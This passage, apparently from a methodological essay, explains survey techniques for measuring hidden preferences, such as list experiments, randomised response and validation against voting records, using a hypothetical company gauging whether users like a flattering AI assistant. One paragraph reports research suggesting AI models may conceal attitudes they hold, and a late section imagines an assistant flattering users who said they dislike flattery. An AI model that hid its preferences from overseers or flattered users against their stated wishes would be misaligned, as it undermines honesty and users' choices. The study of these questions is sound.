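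This calculation assumes that the fifth statement doesn't change how people count the other four ("no design effects") and that people include the fifth statement whenever it is true of them ("no liars"). If a third of those who like flattery left that statement out of their count, the same averages would mean that 45% like it. The design also fails to protect anyone who answers "five", because that answer reveals that they like flattery.

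The statistician Stanley Warner introduced another technique, randomised response, in 1965. In a common version, each person tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Of 1,000 people, about 500 will say yes because of the coin. If 700 say yes, the other 200 yeses come from the 500 people who answered the question, so about 40% like flattery.

Some people may refuse to say yes even when the coin tells them to, because it feels like a confession. If a tenth of the people who should say yes say no, the company will get 630 yeses instead of 700. It will subtract the expected 500, attribute the remaining 130 to the 500 people who answered the question, and conclude that only 26% like flattery.

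Researchers can estimate this kind of disobedience by giving two groups different odds of a forced yes, a method that *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* traces to Clark and Desharnais. Suppose the coin forces a yes half the time in one group and a quarter of the time in the other, and 55% of the first group and 40% of the second say yes. Lowering the chance of a forced yes by 25 points has lowered the share of yeses by 15 points. Only people who dislike flattery and follow the instructions would answer differently when the odds change, so they must make up 15/25, or 60%, of respondents.

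In the first group, half of that 60% say yes because of the coin, which accounts for 30 of the 55 points. The other 25 points are people who like flattery and follow the instructions. The remaining 15% of respondents say no whatever the coin shows, so the company can't tell whether they like flattery. It can conclude that between 25% and 40% of people like flattery, provided that the same share of people disobey the instructions in both groups and that those who disobey always say no.

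### Endorsements and birthdays

An endorsement experiment avoids asking about the sensitive preference. The company could ask everyone to rate a new assistant, after telling a randomly chosen half that it flatters its users. Higher ratings in that half would suggest that people like flattery. But the difference in ratings doesn't show what share of people like it, since a small average rise could mean that everyone rated the assistant slightly higher or that a few people rated it much higher. To estimate that share, the company needs a statistical model of how liking flattery affects ratings.

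The crosswise model, a more recent form of randomised response, uses a second question instead of a coin. The company asks people whether they like flattery and whether their mother's birthday is in January or February, and they say only whether their two answers are the same or different. Suppose a sixth of mothers have birthdays in those months. If 40% of people like flattery, the share who say "same" will be

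0.4 × 1/6 + 0.6 × 5/6 ≈ 57%.

The company can work backwards from 57% to 40%. Neither "same" nor "different" sounds like an admission, which should make people less inclined to disobey. The calculation assumes that the company knows how common the birthdays are and that people answer both questions carefully.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) offers a reward for honesty instead of anonymity. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. People earn points for accurate predictions, and also for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. This second score is

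ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean.

The method relies on people treating their own tastes as evidence about other people's. Suppose people who like flattery expect 30% of respondents to like it, while people who dislike it expect 15%. A woman who likes flattery and thinks everyone will be honest expects 30% to say yes. She also expects most people to predict 15%, which brings the average prediction down to about 18.5%. She therefore expects to score about 0.5 for a yes and −0.1 for a no. Someone who dislikes flattery expects about −0.1 for a yes and slightly more than zero for a no, so both expect to score higher by telling the truth.

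Prelec proved that, with enough respondents, honesty is each person's best choice if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that people with the same taste draw the same conclusions about the population, and that they care only about their scores. An embarrassed respondent also cares about how a yes looks, so she will still say no if avoiding embarrassment matters more to her than the 0.6 points she would gain by admitting the truth. The company can't tell from the scores whether the reward was large enough.

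### A test against an election result

Researchers can rarely check these techniques against the truth, because a preference that people hide seldom leaves a public record. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, found an exception in Mississippi's November 2011 vote on a "personhood" amendment, which would have declared that life begins at conception. In a telephone poll the day before, 44% of likely voters said they would oppose the amendment, yet it lost by 57.6% to 42.4%. The poll did not miss other results on the ballot in this way, and the researchers knew of no late news that could have changed so many minds.

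They later surveyed 2,655 people who, according to state records, had voted in that election. They chose 19 counties where opposition to the amendment had been unusually high given the vote for the Republican candidate for governor, because they expected many people there to hide a "no" vote. In those counties, 65.3% had voted no. When asked directly, about 30% of the respondents said they had voted no, or 40% of those who said either yes or no. Most respondents also answered at least one indirect question.

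| Method | Estimated "no" vote | Average error across counties |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% | −24.9 points |
| List experiment | 44% | −18.0 points |
| Endorsement experiment | about 52% | +2.8 points |
| Randomised response | 63% | +1.5 points |
| Official result | 65.3% | – |

The errors come from models that allow for differences between counties but do not weight for who responded. With weighting, randomised response overestimated the "no" vote by 4.0 points and the endorsement experiment by 6.9, while the list experiment still underestimated it by 14.9.

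In the list experiment, the average count was 1.544 without the amendment and 2.106 with it, which implies that 56% voted yes and 44% no. The 95% confidence interval for the no share runs from 31% to 57%, so even its upper end is too low. The experiment also failed a test of its assumptions, and the researchers could not work out why.

In the endorsement experiment, respondents rated the state's governor, and half of them first heard that he had campaigned for the amendment. Hearing this lowered the share with a favourable opinion of him from about 68% to 63%. The estimate of 52% comes from a simple model fitted to samples of 940 people, while the model that allowed for county differences came much closer to the official count. Without that count, a researcher would have had trouble knowing which model to trust.

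Randomised response did best, but its assumptions also look doubtful. Everyone in the sample had voted, so the truthful answer in a practice round about voting was yes whatever the coin showed, yet about 8% said no. When the researchers asked how the practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads. Under one set of assumptions about people who claimed heads without tossing, the estimated "no" vote falls to 54.9%, which is still much closer to the official result than the estimate from the direct question.

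The coin also gave less protection than it seemed to. Respondents were told to say yes if the coin landed heads or if they had voted yes. Anyone who followed the instructions and said no revealed that they had not voted yes, which people in Mississippi seemed reluctant to admit. More than a quarter of those asked said no anyway. They may not have noticed what their answer revealed, or tossing a coin may have made the interview feel more private than it was. In either case, the good result does not show that the technique works for the reason its designers intended.

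The study is strong evidence that indirect questions can uncover hidden votes. But it covers one issue, in counties chosen because voters there were likely to conceal their votes, and the response rate was about 5%. The flattery company therefore could not assume that randomised response would come within two points of the truth in its own survey.

### When a higher estimate is a worse one

When researchers have no official result to check against, they often judge an indirect technique by whether it gives a higher estimate of an embarrassing trait's prevalence than a direct question does. This "more is better" rule assumes that people sometimes deny the trait but never falsely claim it.

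Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested that assumption by asking about things almost nobody has experienced. In a survey of 1,685 members of a German online panel, they asked a third of the respondents directly and used the crosswise model for the rest. Nobody asked directly reported having received a donated organ, and only two of 547 reported Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise model produced estimates of 8% and 5%.

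It also put excessive drinking 12 points above the direct estimate. Under the "more is better" rule, this would count as a success, but if the technique can produce false positives for organ transplants, it can also produce them for heavy drinking.

Careless answering is one possible cause. Suppose nobody likes flattery, but a tenth of respondents choose "same" or "different" at random. With the birthdays described earlier, 80% would say "same", and the company would conclude that 5% like flattery. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, so they exaggerate rare traits the most. Höglinger and Diekmann found some signs that people had rushed the instructions and that some birthday-style questions didn't produce the expected answers, but neither problem explained all the errors.

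Comparing an estimate with an official total, as the Mississippi study did, can miss such errors. Höglinger and Diekmann also used the crosswise model to ask whether people had a German university entrance qualification, and checked each answer against the person's earlier response. About 7% were false positives, but the estimate was still close to the true share because false negatives almost exactly cancelled them.

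Wolter and Diekmann (2021), in *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, repeated the test with 2,607 students in Germany and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel. The crosswise model produced estimates of up to 15% for traits that nobody should have had. List experiments did better, showing no sign of false positives in five of six tests.

Other evidence on list experiments is less reassuring. Wolter and Diekmann describe a study by Riambau and Ostwald in which a list experiment implied that 12% of respondents had received a dinner invitation from the prime minister of Singapore. Kuhn and Vivyan compared answers about voting with official records in New Zealand and London. Their list experiments did not make non-voters more honest but made more actual voters appear not to have voted. The turnout estimate moved closer to the truth because these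 new errors offset non-voters' false claims to have voted. The older forms of randomised response may be less prone to false positives. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, checked individual answers and found false positive rates above 10% for the crosswise model but no such problem for the older forms.

Schnapp proposed correcting the crosswise model by asking people afterwards whether they had answered at random. Wolter and Diekmann tried this and advise against it. The correction relies on careless respondents to answer this question carefully and honestly, so their answers to it need checking too. The same problem arises when a company asks people whether they lied.

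Later versions of the crosswise model include a check for some kinds of misreporting. *Controlling social desirability bias*, a survey on Islamophobia at a university, used one and found no sign of systematic bias. Its estimate was higher than the one from direct questioning, but the paper acknowledges that the data cannot show whether people had become more honest or false positives had inflated the figure. *Robustness against lying of the confidence interval for a fraction of population* (2026) reports simulations in which the crosswise model's confidence intervals performed well when some respondents lied. The simulations give equal weight to shame and boasting, which seems unlikely to suit a question that embarrasses people in only one direction.

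### What thirty years of list experiments found

For most topics, researchers have neither an official record to check answers against nor a trait that nobody has. They can still compare direct answers with estimates from list experiments. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, collected 264 such comparisons from 92 papers, dating from the first list experiment in 1984 to the end of 2017.

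They also set out a theory of when people misreport because a question is sensitive. According to their "social reference theory", it happens only if four conditions hold:

- the respondent has someone in mind, such as the interviewer, a spouse, the government or themselves
- they think this person could learn or guess their answer
- they think this person prefers a particular answer
- they expect a different answer to have a cost, from embarrassment to prison

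List experiments and randomised response target the second condition by making the respondent's answer harder to guess. They can't help a respondent who doesn't want to admit even to herself that she likes flattery, because she knows which items she is counting.

The table gives the average gap between direct questions and list experiments, in percentage points. A negative gap means fewer people reported the attitude or behaviour when asked directly.

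| Topic | Expected misreporting | Studies | Average gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Too little | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Voter turnout | Too much | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | Too little | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too little | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Attitudes to gay people | Too little | 16 | −1 | −8 to +6 |
| Attitudes to gay people | Too much | 5 | −2 | −19 to +14 |
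| Authoritarian regimes | Too little | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Authoritarian regimes | Too much | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 |

The largest gaps concern authoritarian regimes, where people may fear punishment as well as embarrassment. The results for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who had expected people to hide it. Respondents may have been honest, or the lists may not have made them feel safe enough to stop hiding their prejudice. A small average gap could also conceal groups that misreport in opposite directions. The wording of a question can also matter within a single topic. In a survey of 1,927 Kenyans, similar shares reported receiving money from politicians under both methods, but more people admitted on the list that the money had influenced their vote.

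Most of the average gaps are smaller than people who worry about dishonest surveys might expect. But the gaps measure concealment only if the list experiments are accurate, and in Mississippi the list experiment recovered only a small part of what people had hidden. Blair and colleagues stress that their study is not a validation study. They also note that list experiments are too imprecise to rule out moderate bias, and that researchers may not have published the ones that failed.

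List experiments are imprecise because they hide individual answers. In one of their calculations, with 2,000 respondents and typical lists, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. The list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision. With the flattery company's 1,000 respondents, a list estimate of 30% would have a 95% interval from about 19% to 41%. That range includes both the 20% who said yes and the 40% implied if half of those who like flattery deny it.

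A biased but precise answer can therefore be closer to the truth on average than an unbiased but noisy one. *Errata*, a list of corrections to the article, says that a direct question has to be wrong by more than 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 points with 2,000, before a list experiment is likely to do better. By this standard, 98 of the 264 list experiments were probably less accurate than asking directly. Only 59 were large enough both to beat a direct question and to detect its bias reliably.

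Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on only one, roughly halves the variance. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used two lists to ask participants in online studies about submitting work done with AI. It tested whether the sensitive statement had changed people's answers to the other statements and found no evidence that it had. The order of the lists may have affected the results, but the estimate of that effect was too imprecise to tell.

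*Unbiased and Accurate* (Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud 2025) proposes a technique called the ballot-bag. In a field experiment on irregular migration in Egypt, direct questions were biased, and the ballot-bag's estimates were close to those of a list experiment but much more precise. Agreement with a list experiment is some evidence of accuracy, but it is weaker than agreement with an official record, because both techniques could miss the same people.

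Researchers have also run list experiments on AI models. In *Hidden Topics* (2026), Claude Sonnet and Gemini appeared to approve of some sensitive statements that they did not endorse when asked directly. The paper treats this as consistent with either concealed preferences or company policies that suppress certain answers. Nobody has an independent record of what these models approve of, so it is hard to rule out that the longer list changed how the models counted.

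If the flattery company has no indirect survey, it might borrow a correction from past research. Across the 196 comparisons in which Blair and colleagues expected underreporting, the average gap was −4 points, which would raise the company's 20% to 24%. But the true gap varies widely between studies, and under their model 95% of gaps would lie between −26 and +19 points. Taken literally, that range would put the share who like flattery anywhere from 1% to 46%. Also, none of the main topics they studied closely resembles flattery.

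### Honesty under protection

A company that uses one of these designs still needs a concealment model. With a list experiment, for example, it has to assume that people are honest when nobody can identify their answer, but not that they are honest when asked outright. The assumption it still makes is usually weaker, and researchers can test parts of it. Varying the coin odds can expose people who refuse to say yes, and asking about something rare, such as having had an organ transplant, can expose false positives.

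The tests are least useful for detecting respondents who still conceal their preference when the survey design protects them. A man who likes flattery but never counts it on a list gives the same total he would give if he disliked it. Of the 166 list experiments with enough information to test, 160 passed a standard check for design effects, but they could have passed even if many respondents had left out the sensitive statement.

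With most of these designs, the company also learns how many people like flattery but not which ones. In the randomised response survey with 700 yeses, a person who said yes has about a 57% chance of liking flattery, compared with 40% for respondents overall. Knowing the overall share may be enough to choose an assistant's default manner, but not to decide whether to flatter a particular user. The Bayesian truth serum does collect individual answers, but it doesn't hide them and instead gives people a reason to be honest.

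## Evidence from outside the feedback

Even a well-designed survey collects only what people choose to say. The company could also look for evidence that some other process produced, such as official records, choices made in private, logs of how people use its product, or signs that a speaker is lying. Any of these might show how often people hide a liking for flattery. But each measures something slightly different from what the company wants to know, so each needs a bridging assumption to connect the two. (All figures about flattery in this section are invented.)

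### Official records

Researchers know a lot about false answers to the question of whether people voted, because many governments record who turned out. *A small-area ecological approach for estimating vote changes and their determinants* (2025) cites a study of 184 elections in 55 countries in which surveys overestimated turnout by almost 15%. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) reports that 91.6% of respondents to a survey about Estonia's 2023 parliamentary election said they had voted or would vote, while adjusted turnout was 70.7%.

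Gaps like these don't prove that people lied. Some of the Estonians may have meant to vote and then stayed home, and people who vote may be more willing to answer surveys. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare each person's answer with their turnout record.

Enamorado and Imai (2020), in *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records*, compared survey answers with voter records for the 2016 US presidential election. They searched a file of more than 180 million registered voters for every respondent to two surveys, the American National Election Studies (ANES), with 4,271 respondents, and the Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES), with 64,600. Turnout was about 59%, but 76% of ANES respondents and 84% of CCES respondents said they had voted.

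Among respondents whom the researchers found in the file with no vote recorded, 31% to 34% in the ANES and about 44% in the CCES said they had voted. Among those with a recorded vote, at least 93% said they had voted. So for this question, false claims of voting were common and denials of having voted were rare, and the researchers measured both rates instead of assuming them.

The researchers did have to assume that they had matched respondents to the right voter records. The surveys and the voter file share no identifying number, so a computer program compared names, ages and addresses and estimated the probability that two entries belonged to the same person. The researchers then reviewed the matches by hand and rejected 284 of them in the ANES. In 124 of these, the program had apparently picked a relative with the same name in the same household. If a son had voted and his father had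 not, this kind of error could make the son's truthful answer look false.

Berent, Krosnick and Lupia (2016), in *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys*, question whether official records are more accurate than people's own reports of voting. They argue that matching survey respondents to those records misses many real voters, who then count as nonvoters. Enamorado and Imai reply that the registration lists used to judge the matching are inflated by people who have died or moved. Their strongest evidence comes from respondents who said they voted but were matched to records showing they hadn't, since a failed match can't explain those false claims.

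The dispute is not fully settled, because matching still involves judgement. Reviewing matches by hand lowered the estimated turnout of ANES respondents from 65.0% to 59.8%, close to the official figure. In the CCES, where many addresses were missing, it lowered the estimate from 55.7% to 50.3%, which is too low. Enamorado and Imai therefore consider the review more suitable for the ANES than for the CCES. That seems reasonable, but it means they relied partly on the official total to decide which individual matches to trust.

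Official records can show whether people voted, but no comparable record shows who likes flattery. Even if one existed, it would record what people did, which can differ from what they prefer. For example, some people vote out of duty when they would rather stay at home. People who answer falsely about voting may also have simply forgotten whether they voted. Comparing answers with records shows how often they disagree, but an analyst still has to decide what the actions express and why people misreported them.

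### Changing who can see the answer

The company can also learn about concealment by varying the audience. Suppose it randomly assigns people to answer a question about flattery either in front of colleagues or on a private form, and 20% of the first group and 32% of the second say yes. Because the assignment was random, the company can attribute the difference to the audience.

If nobody falsely claims to like flattery and everyone is honest on the form, 32% like it, and 37.5% of them hide it in front of colleagues. But if a quarter of those who like flattery deny it on the form, the true share is about 43%, and about 53% of them hide it in front of colleagues. The experiment shows how much more people hide in front of colleagues than on the form, so to calculate a hiding rate, the company must assume how much they hide on the form.

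The turnout surveys give reason to doubt that privacy makes people completely honest. The CCES is conducted online without an interviewer, yet an earlier check found that over half of the nonvoters in its 2008 survey claimed to have voted. Hanmer, Banks and White suggest in *Experiments to Reduce the Over-Reporting of Voting* that many people think of themselves as voters and want to keep doing so. Some may also treat a question about one election as a question about what kind of citizen they are. Removing the interviewer does little to address either reason for misreporting.

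Comparing audiences without random assignment can also mislead. In the 2016 ANES, 78.0% of people interviewed face to face said they had voted, against 75.3% of those who answered online. Enamorado and Imai checked the records and found that more of the face-to-face group had voted, roughly 63% against 59%. The gap between claims and records was, if anything, slightly smaller when an interviewer was present, so it would be a mistake to attribute the higher reported turnout to false claims prompted by interviewers.

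Secret ballots have an advantage over private forms because people who vote against what they want become slightly less likely to get it, while people who lie on a form lose nothing. In most elections, however, voters choose between parties with many policies. A party that opposes a reform may win because of its position on taxes, and its victory is then weak evidence of what voters think of the reform. The Mississippi referendum was unusually informative because it put a single question to the same people whom researchers later surveyed.

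### Logs of what people use

Technology companies rarely need to run a ballot, because they can watch what their customers do. A log of who keeps a flattering assistant switched on seems to avoid the problem of concealment, since most people aren't thinking about how their settings look. Inferring preferences from the log still requires assuming that people use what they want, and there is good evidence that this assumption can fail.

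Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, tested it with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's usual feed ranked posts by engagement, showing people those they were likely to reply to, share or linger over. A browser extension collected the first ten posts each person would have seen in this feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The participants then saw all the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

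Participants rated posts from the engagement-ranked feed slightly higher overall than posts from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks posts by engagement. Someone judging by time spent would conclude that users preferred the ranked feed, even though users said they didn't want its political posts.

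The ratings are also reported preferences, so they don't establish what people truly want or show that their engagement is just a bad habit. People may enjoy an angry post and not want to admit it to a researcher. Another of the study's results makes this a little less likely to be the full explanation. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each person's feed from the posts that person had rated highest, attacks on the reader's own political side became rarer, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People trying to seem high-minded would presumably have given both kinds of attack low ratings.

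Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a company that cared only about its users' happiness could still misjudge what they want. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

In their model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. After each post, the reflective self remains interested with probability s. Once it has lost interest, the user would like to leave, but with probability m the impulsive self carries on to another post, and it may do so repeatedly. If each post is worth v to an interested reader and the time it takes is worth W, the expected number of posts in a visit is

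1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m),

and the visit's expected value to the reflective self is

(v − W)/(1 − s) − mW/(1 − m).

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1. With s = 0.5 and m = 0, a user reads two posts on average and gains 4. The company changes its content and finds that users now read four posts on average. If the new content holds their interest for longer (s = 0.75), their gain has doubled to 8. If it is only harder to put down (m = 2/3), their gain has halved to 2. The company can't tell from the length of visits which has happened.

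If the company keeps making its content harder to put down, visits grow to an average of six posts, at which point the user gains nothing. Beyond that, the reflective self decides not to visit, and use drops suddenly to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why some of the heaviest social media users abruptly delete their accounts.

The model also suggests that a person's decision to return to a site is better evidence of what they want than the length of their stay, because the reflective self decides whether to open the site. Similarly, for the flattery company, a customer's deliberate choice to turn flattery on would be better evidence than a long conversation with a flattering assistant. But this advice depends on treating the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they chose to do so, and the no-free-lunch theorem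 explains why they could not have settled the matter from conduct alone.

### Signs of lying

A different approach is to look for evidence in how people speak, as Armstrong proposed in *Using lying to detect human values* (2018). He starts from a puzzle. We have all seen someone hesitate or grimace while claiming a value they plainly don't hold. Yet if nobody can deduce a person's values from their behaviour, it is odd that we can recognise such a claim as a lie.

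His answer is that people have a model of their own values and use much the same model to interpret others. Their values therefore feel like facts to them, and lying about a value triggers the same reactions as lying about a fact. If so, developers could train an AI to detect lies about facts, then apply it to a large collection of statements about people's values and preferences.

Factual lies are useful for training the detector because they can be checked. If a man says he was in Paris on Tuesday, someone can find out whether he was. Asking people whether they were honest about their preferences leads to a regress, because their answers could also be dishonest. The detector would learn from checked examples, and the only untested step would be applying it to values. That step assumes that lying about values resembles lying about facts, which Armstrong calls a normative assumption.

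Armstrong proposes a detector but has not trained one, and his account of how evolution produced these reactions is speculative. A reader objects that most people who claim values they lack are not lying. In his experience, they sincerely think of themselves as kind or fond of animals and overlook behaviour that contradicts this. A detector of deliberate lies would classify them all as truthful. Hanmer and colleagues' explanation for false claims about voting is consistent with this objection, since a person who thinks of herself as a voter may feel no guilt in saying she voted.

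A detector would also have to be well calibrated on preferences, and small errors matter. Suppose that, on factual questions, the company's detector flags 70% of lies and 20% of true statements. It then flags 220 of the 800 people who denied liking flattery. If x of them were lying,

0.7x + 0.2(800 − x) = 220,

so x is 120, and 320 of the 1,000 respondents like flattery (assuming that all 200 yeses were honest). But people may lie more smoothly about their tastes than about facts. If the detector catches only 50% of such lies, the same 220 flags imply 200 liars and a total of 400. Or honest people may squirm because the question is embarrassing. If the detector flags 25% of honest noes, there are only about 44 liars, and the total is 244.

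The company can't find out which of these is right by testing the detector on more factual lies. It would need statements about flattery that it already knew to be true or false, which it could use to estimate the hiding rate directly.

Researchers can discourage lying by convincing participants that a lie detector or breath sample will reveal the truth, whether or not it can. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline, after a 1971 article by Jones and Sigall on the dream of a direct pipeline to the soul. A smoker who believes in the test expects that denying it would expose them as both a smoker and a liar. In studies of smoking and drug use, people who believed in the test were more likely to tell the truth.

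Hanmer and colleagues used a version without the deception. After the 2010 US midterm elections, they asked 2,517 people whether they had voted, using one of three wordings chosen at random. In one wording, the researchers said they would check the answers against public records, which they did. Among people who had not voted according to the records, 24.8% of those who got the standard question claimed to have voted, compared with 17.2% of those who had been warned. With a gentler wording, in which the researchers mentioned only that some people who say they voted did not, the share was about 20%, but that drop could have been due to chance.

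Because the researchers had the records, they could see that the warning had made answers more accurate and not just different. They could also see that it had removed less than a third of the false claims. A researcher without records who assumed that everyone tells the truth under such a warning would have left more than two thirds of the error uncorrected.

For flattery, the company would have to bluff, since it has no machine that can read people's tastes. It would need to assume that people believed the bluff and that those who changed their answers moved towards the truth. A nervous respondent who thought the machine might report that he liked flattery could falsely confess to it in advance.

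### Fallen regimes

Sometimes the pressure to conceal disappears for a whole country at once. Kuran published his article on unanticipated revolutions in April 1989, using the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions as examples. The Berlin Wall fell that November, and other communist governments in Eastern Europe soon followed. Regimes that had seemed to have broad public support lost it within months, which is hard to explain unless many people had been hiding what they thought.

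Neither public silence nor the size of a protest measures how many people are hiding their discontent. In Kuran's theory, each person has a threshold, which is the share of others who must speak out before they will. Suppose 1,000 citizens are unhappy, and the first will protest alone, the second will join one protester, the third will join two, and so on. All 1,000 end up in the street. If the second citizen is slightly more cautious and waits for two protesters, nobody joins the first and the country looks calm, even though just as many citizens are unhappy.

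After a regime falls, researchers can ask people what they had really thought of it, but Kuran points out that a revolution gives people who were content with the old order a reason to claim that they had always been against it. Something similar happens in the flattery survey under his model. A change in expectations alone raised the number of yeses from 200 to 700, although 500 people leaned towards liking flattery throughout. An analyst who took the second figure as accurate would replace an underestimate of 300 people with an overestimate of 200.

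People may also misremember without meaning to deceive. *A small-area ecological approach for estimating vote changes and their determinants* cites research in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany that followed the same voters over time. Those who had switched parties were much more likely than others to misreport their earlier vote, even though they had not been through anything like a revolution. A record made before the fall, such as a private diary, would be better evidence than a recollection, but fewer people leave one.

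### From the people checked to everyone else

Even a perfect check covers only some people, and others may hide their preferences at a different rate. Suppose the company gets reliable evidence about one group of customers and finds that half of those who like flattery deny it. In a second group, 20% say they like flattery, and all of them are telling the truth. If the company applies the first group's hiding rate, it will conclude that 0.2 / (1 − 0.5), or 40%, of the second group like flattery. If the second group's hiding rate is really 0.2, the correct figure is 0.2 / (1 − 0.2), or 25%.

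The estimate could easily be too low instead. A company usually needs consent to check people's private conduct, and those who agree may have less to hide. If their hiding rate is 0.2 and everyone else's is 0.5, the company will report 25% when it should report 40%.

Turnout again shows how large such differences can be. The table gives the share of nonvoters who claimed to have voted, though the researchers did not all identify nonvoters the same way.

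| Survey | Nonvoters who said they had voted |
|---|---|
| CCES, 2008 | over 50% |
| Hanmer and colleagues, 2010, standard question | 25% |
| Hanmer and colleagues, 2010, with warning | 17% |
| ANES, 2016 | 31–34% |
| CCES, 2016 | about 44% |

Suppose 80% of people in a new survey say they voted, and no voter denies having voted. True turnout among them is about 73% if 25% of nonvoters falsely claim to have voted, and about 64% if 44% do. All of these surveys took place in one country within eight years and asked about much the same act, so borrowing a rate from another country or subject would be riskier still.

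The rate also varies between kinds of people. Enamorado and Imai found that nonvoters with more education, a party allegiance or an interest in politics were more likely to say they had voted. *The Accuracy and Value of Voter Validation in National Surveys* reports that people who had been in one study for thirty years made fewer false claims than people in two surveys from 2016. Perhaps they had come to trust the researchers, or perhaps people who stay in a study that long are unusually conscientious.

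Some of these differences are visible, and an analyst can allow for them, for example by estimating a separate rate of concealment for each level of education. This assumes that checked and unchecked people with the same education conceal at the same rate. That assumption is weaker than the one needed to apply a single rate to everybody, but the checks can't test it because they contain no information about unchecked people.

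Denmark is a rare case in which researchers could see voting records both for people who took part in a survey and for those who were invited but did not. Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Self-reported Voting and How it Distorts Turnout Models*, used a survey of the 2015 Danish election. Every Dane has a civil registration number, so the researchers could link the survey to the voting records without guessing at name matches. Of 3,145 people invited, 52% took part. According to the records, 93.4% of those who took part had voted, compared with 77.9% of those who did not take part.

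Among the participants, 96.2% said they had voted. The survey therefore overstated turnout by 10 percentage points, about 7 because voters were more likely to take part and about 3 because participants overreported voting. In the US surveys, Enamorado and Imai attributed over 90% of the error to false claims. An analyst who applied that finding to the Danish survey would have corrected mainly for false claims, even though nonresponse caused more of the error.

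The two errors also hid differences between groups. In the records, women were about two and a half points more likely to vote than men, and Danes of immigrant heritage were 25 points less likely to vote than other Danes. Neither gap appeared in the survey answers. Applying the same correction to everyone would have fixed the total but left both gaps hidden.

Imperfect evidence can still narrow the estimate. If the company doesn't know the hiding rate among its unchecked customers, but has good reason to think it lies between 0.2 and 0.5, it can estimate that between 25% and 40% of them like flattery. Without any limit on the hiding rate, the range was 20% to 100%.

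A check can also stop working once people know about it. In ultimatum-game experiments, Treiman and colleagues showed that people will change their behavior, as well as their answers, when they know what a machine will do with it. The participants' motive, however, was probably not embarrassment.

Suppose 450 of the company's 1,000 respondents like flattery and keep it switched on. The company announces that it reads these settings, and 150 of them turn flattery off because they don't want anyone to know they like it. The next log shows 300 users with flattery on. If the company treats the log as a record of what people like, it will wrongly conclude that 150 people changed their minds. One third of the people who like flattery are now hiding it, so the company needs a model of concealment to interpret the log, just as it did for the survey.

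The warning that Hanmer and colleagues gave had the opposite effect because the election was over, so their respondents could change only what they said about voting, not whether they had voted. A customer, however, can change a setting at any time. The company could avoid this problem by relying on logs from before the announcement, though that raises the question of whether it should have been reading them. Those logs will also become less useful as its customers and its assistant change.

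## When a designer decides which desires people hide

The company may never learn how many people hide a liking for flattery, but its assistant has to behave in some way towards the 800 who said no. Its designers will therefore supply a concealment model, whether or not they notice doing so. They can write a hiding rate into the system, train the system on data that implies one, or change nothing and accept the rate that follows. (All figures about the company and its users in this section are invented.)

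### Three ways to supply the assumption

Suppose the designers set the hiding rate at 0.5 and assume that nobody falsely claims to like flattery. Then 200 of the 800 people who said no do like it, and unless the system knows something else about them, it should give each of the 800 a 25% chance of liking it. With a hiding rate of 0.2, the chance is only about 6%, and with a rate of 0.75, it is 75%. People's answers are the same in each case, but if the assumed rate is above two thirds, the system will treat every no as a probable yes, and an assistant that acts on the likelier possibility will flatter everyone who said they didn't like it.

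An explicit prior is at least easy to find and dispute. A critic can ask why the designers chose 0.75 and what would persuade them to lower it.

An assumption in the training data is harder to spot. Suppose the company trains a model on labelled conversations with the assistant to recognise people who like flattery. If the labels come from the survey, the model will learn to recognise people who say yes, and will find about 200 in every 1,000. If the labels come from settings at home, where 450 people keep flattery switched on, it will find about 450. Nobody at the company chose a hiding rate, but the first set of labels implies a rate of zero and the second a rate of about 56%.

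The company could also pay annotators to read the conversations and mark who seems to enjoy being flattered. The hiding rate would then depend on what the annotators believe about people who say they don't enjoy it.

Using only people who openly like flattery as examples might also teach the model signs of openness, such as joking about one's own vanity, that people who hide the same taste don't show.

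The third option is to make no decision. If the company feeds the survey answers straight into its assistant, it assumes that nobody hides anything. If it uses an existing language model to infer what each user wants, it adopts whatever tendencies that model acquired in training, which the company may never have examined.

### Observers' values and the "true self"

If someone denies liking flattery but keeps it switched on, annotators would have to decide whether that person really likes it. Psychologists have found that a similar judgement depends partly on what the observer approves of.

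Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave people short descriptions of someone whose behaviour or beliefs had changed. In their first study, 130 participants said whether the change came from the person's "true self", the deepest and most essential part of them, or from a "surface self", the part learned from others. Participants were more likely to attribute changes for the better to the true self than changes for the worse. In a second study, with 201 participants, people's own moral values influenced which changes they attributed to the true self.

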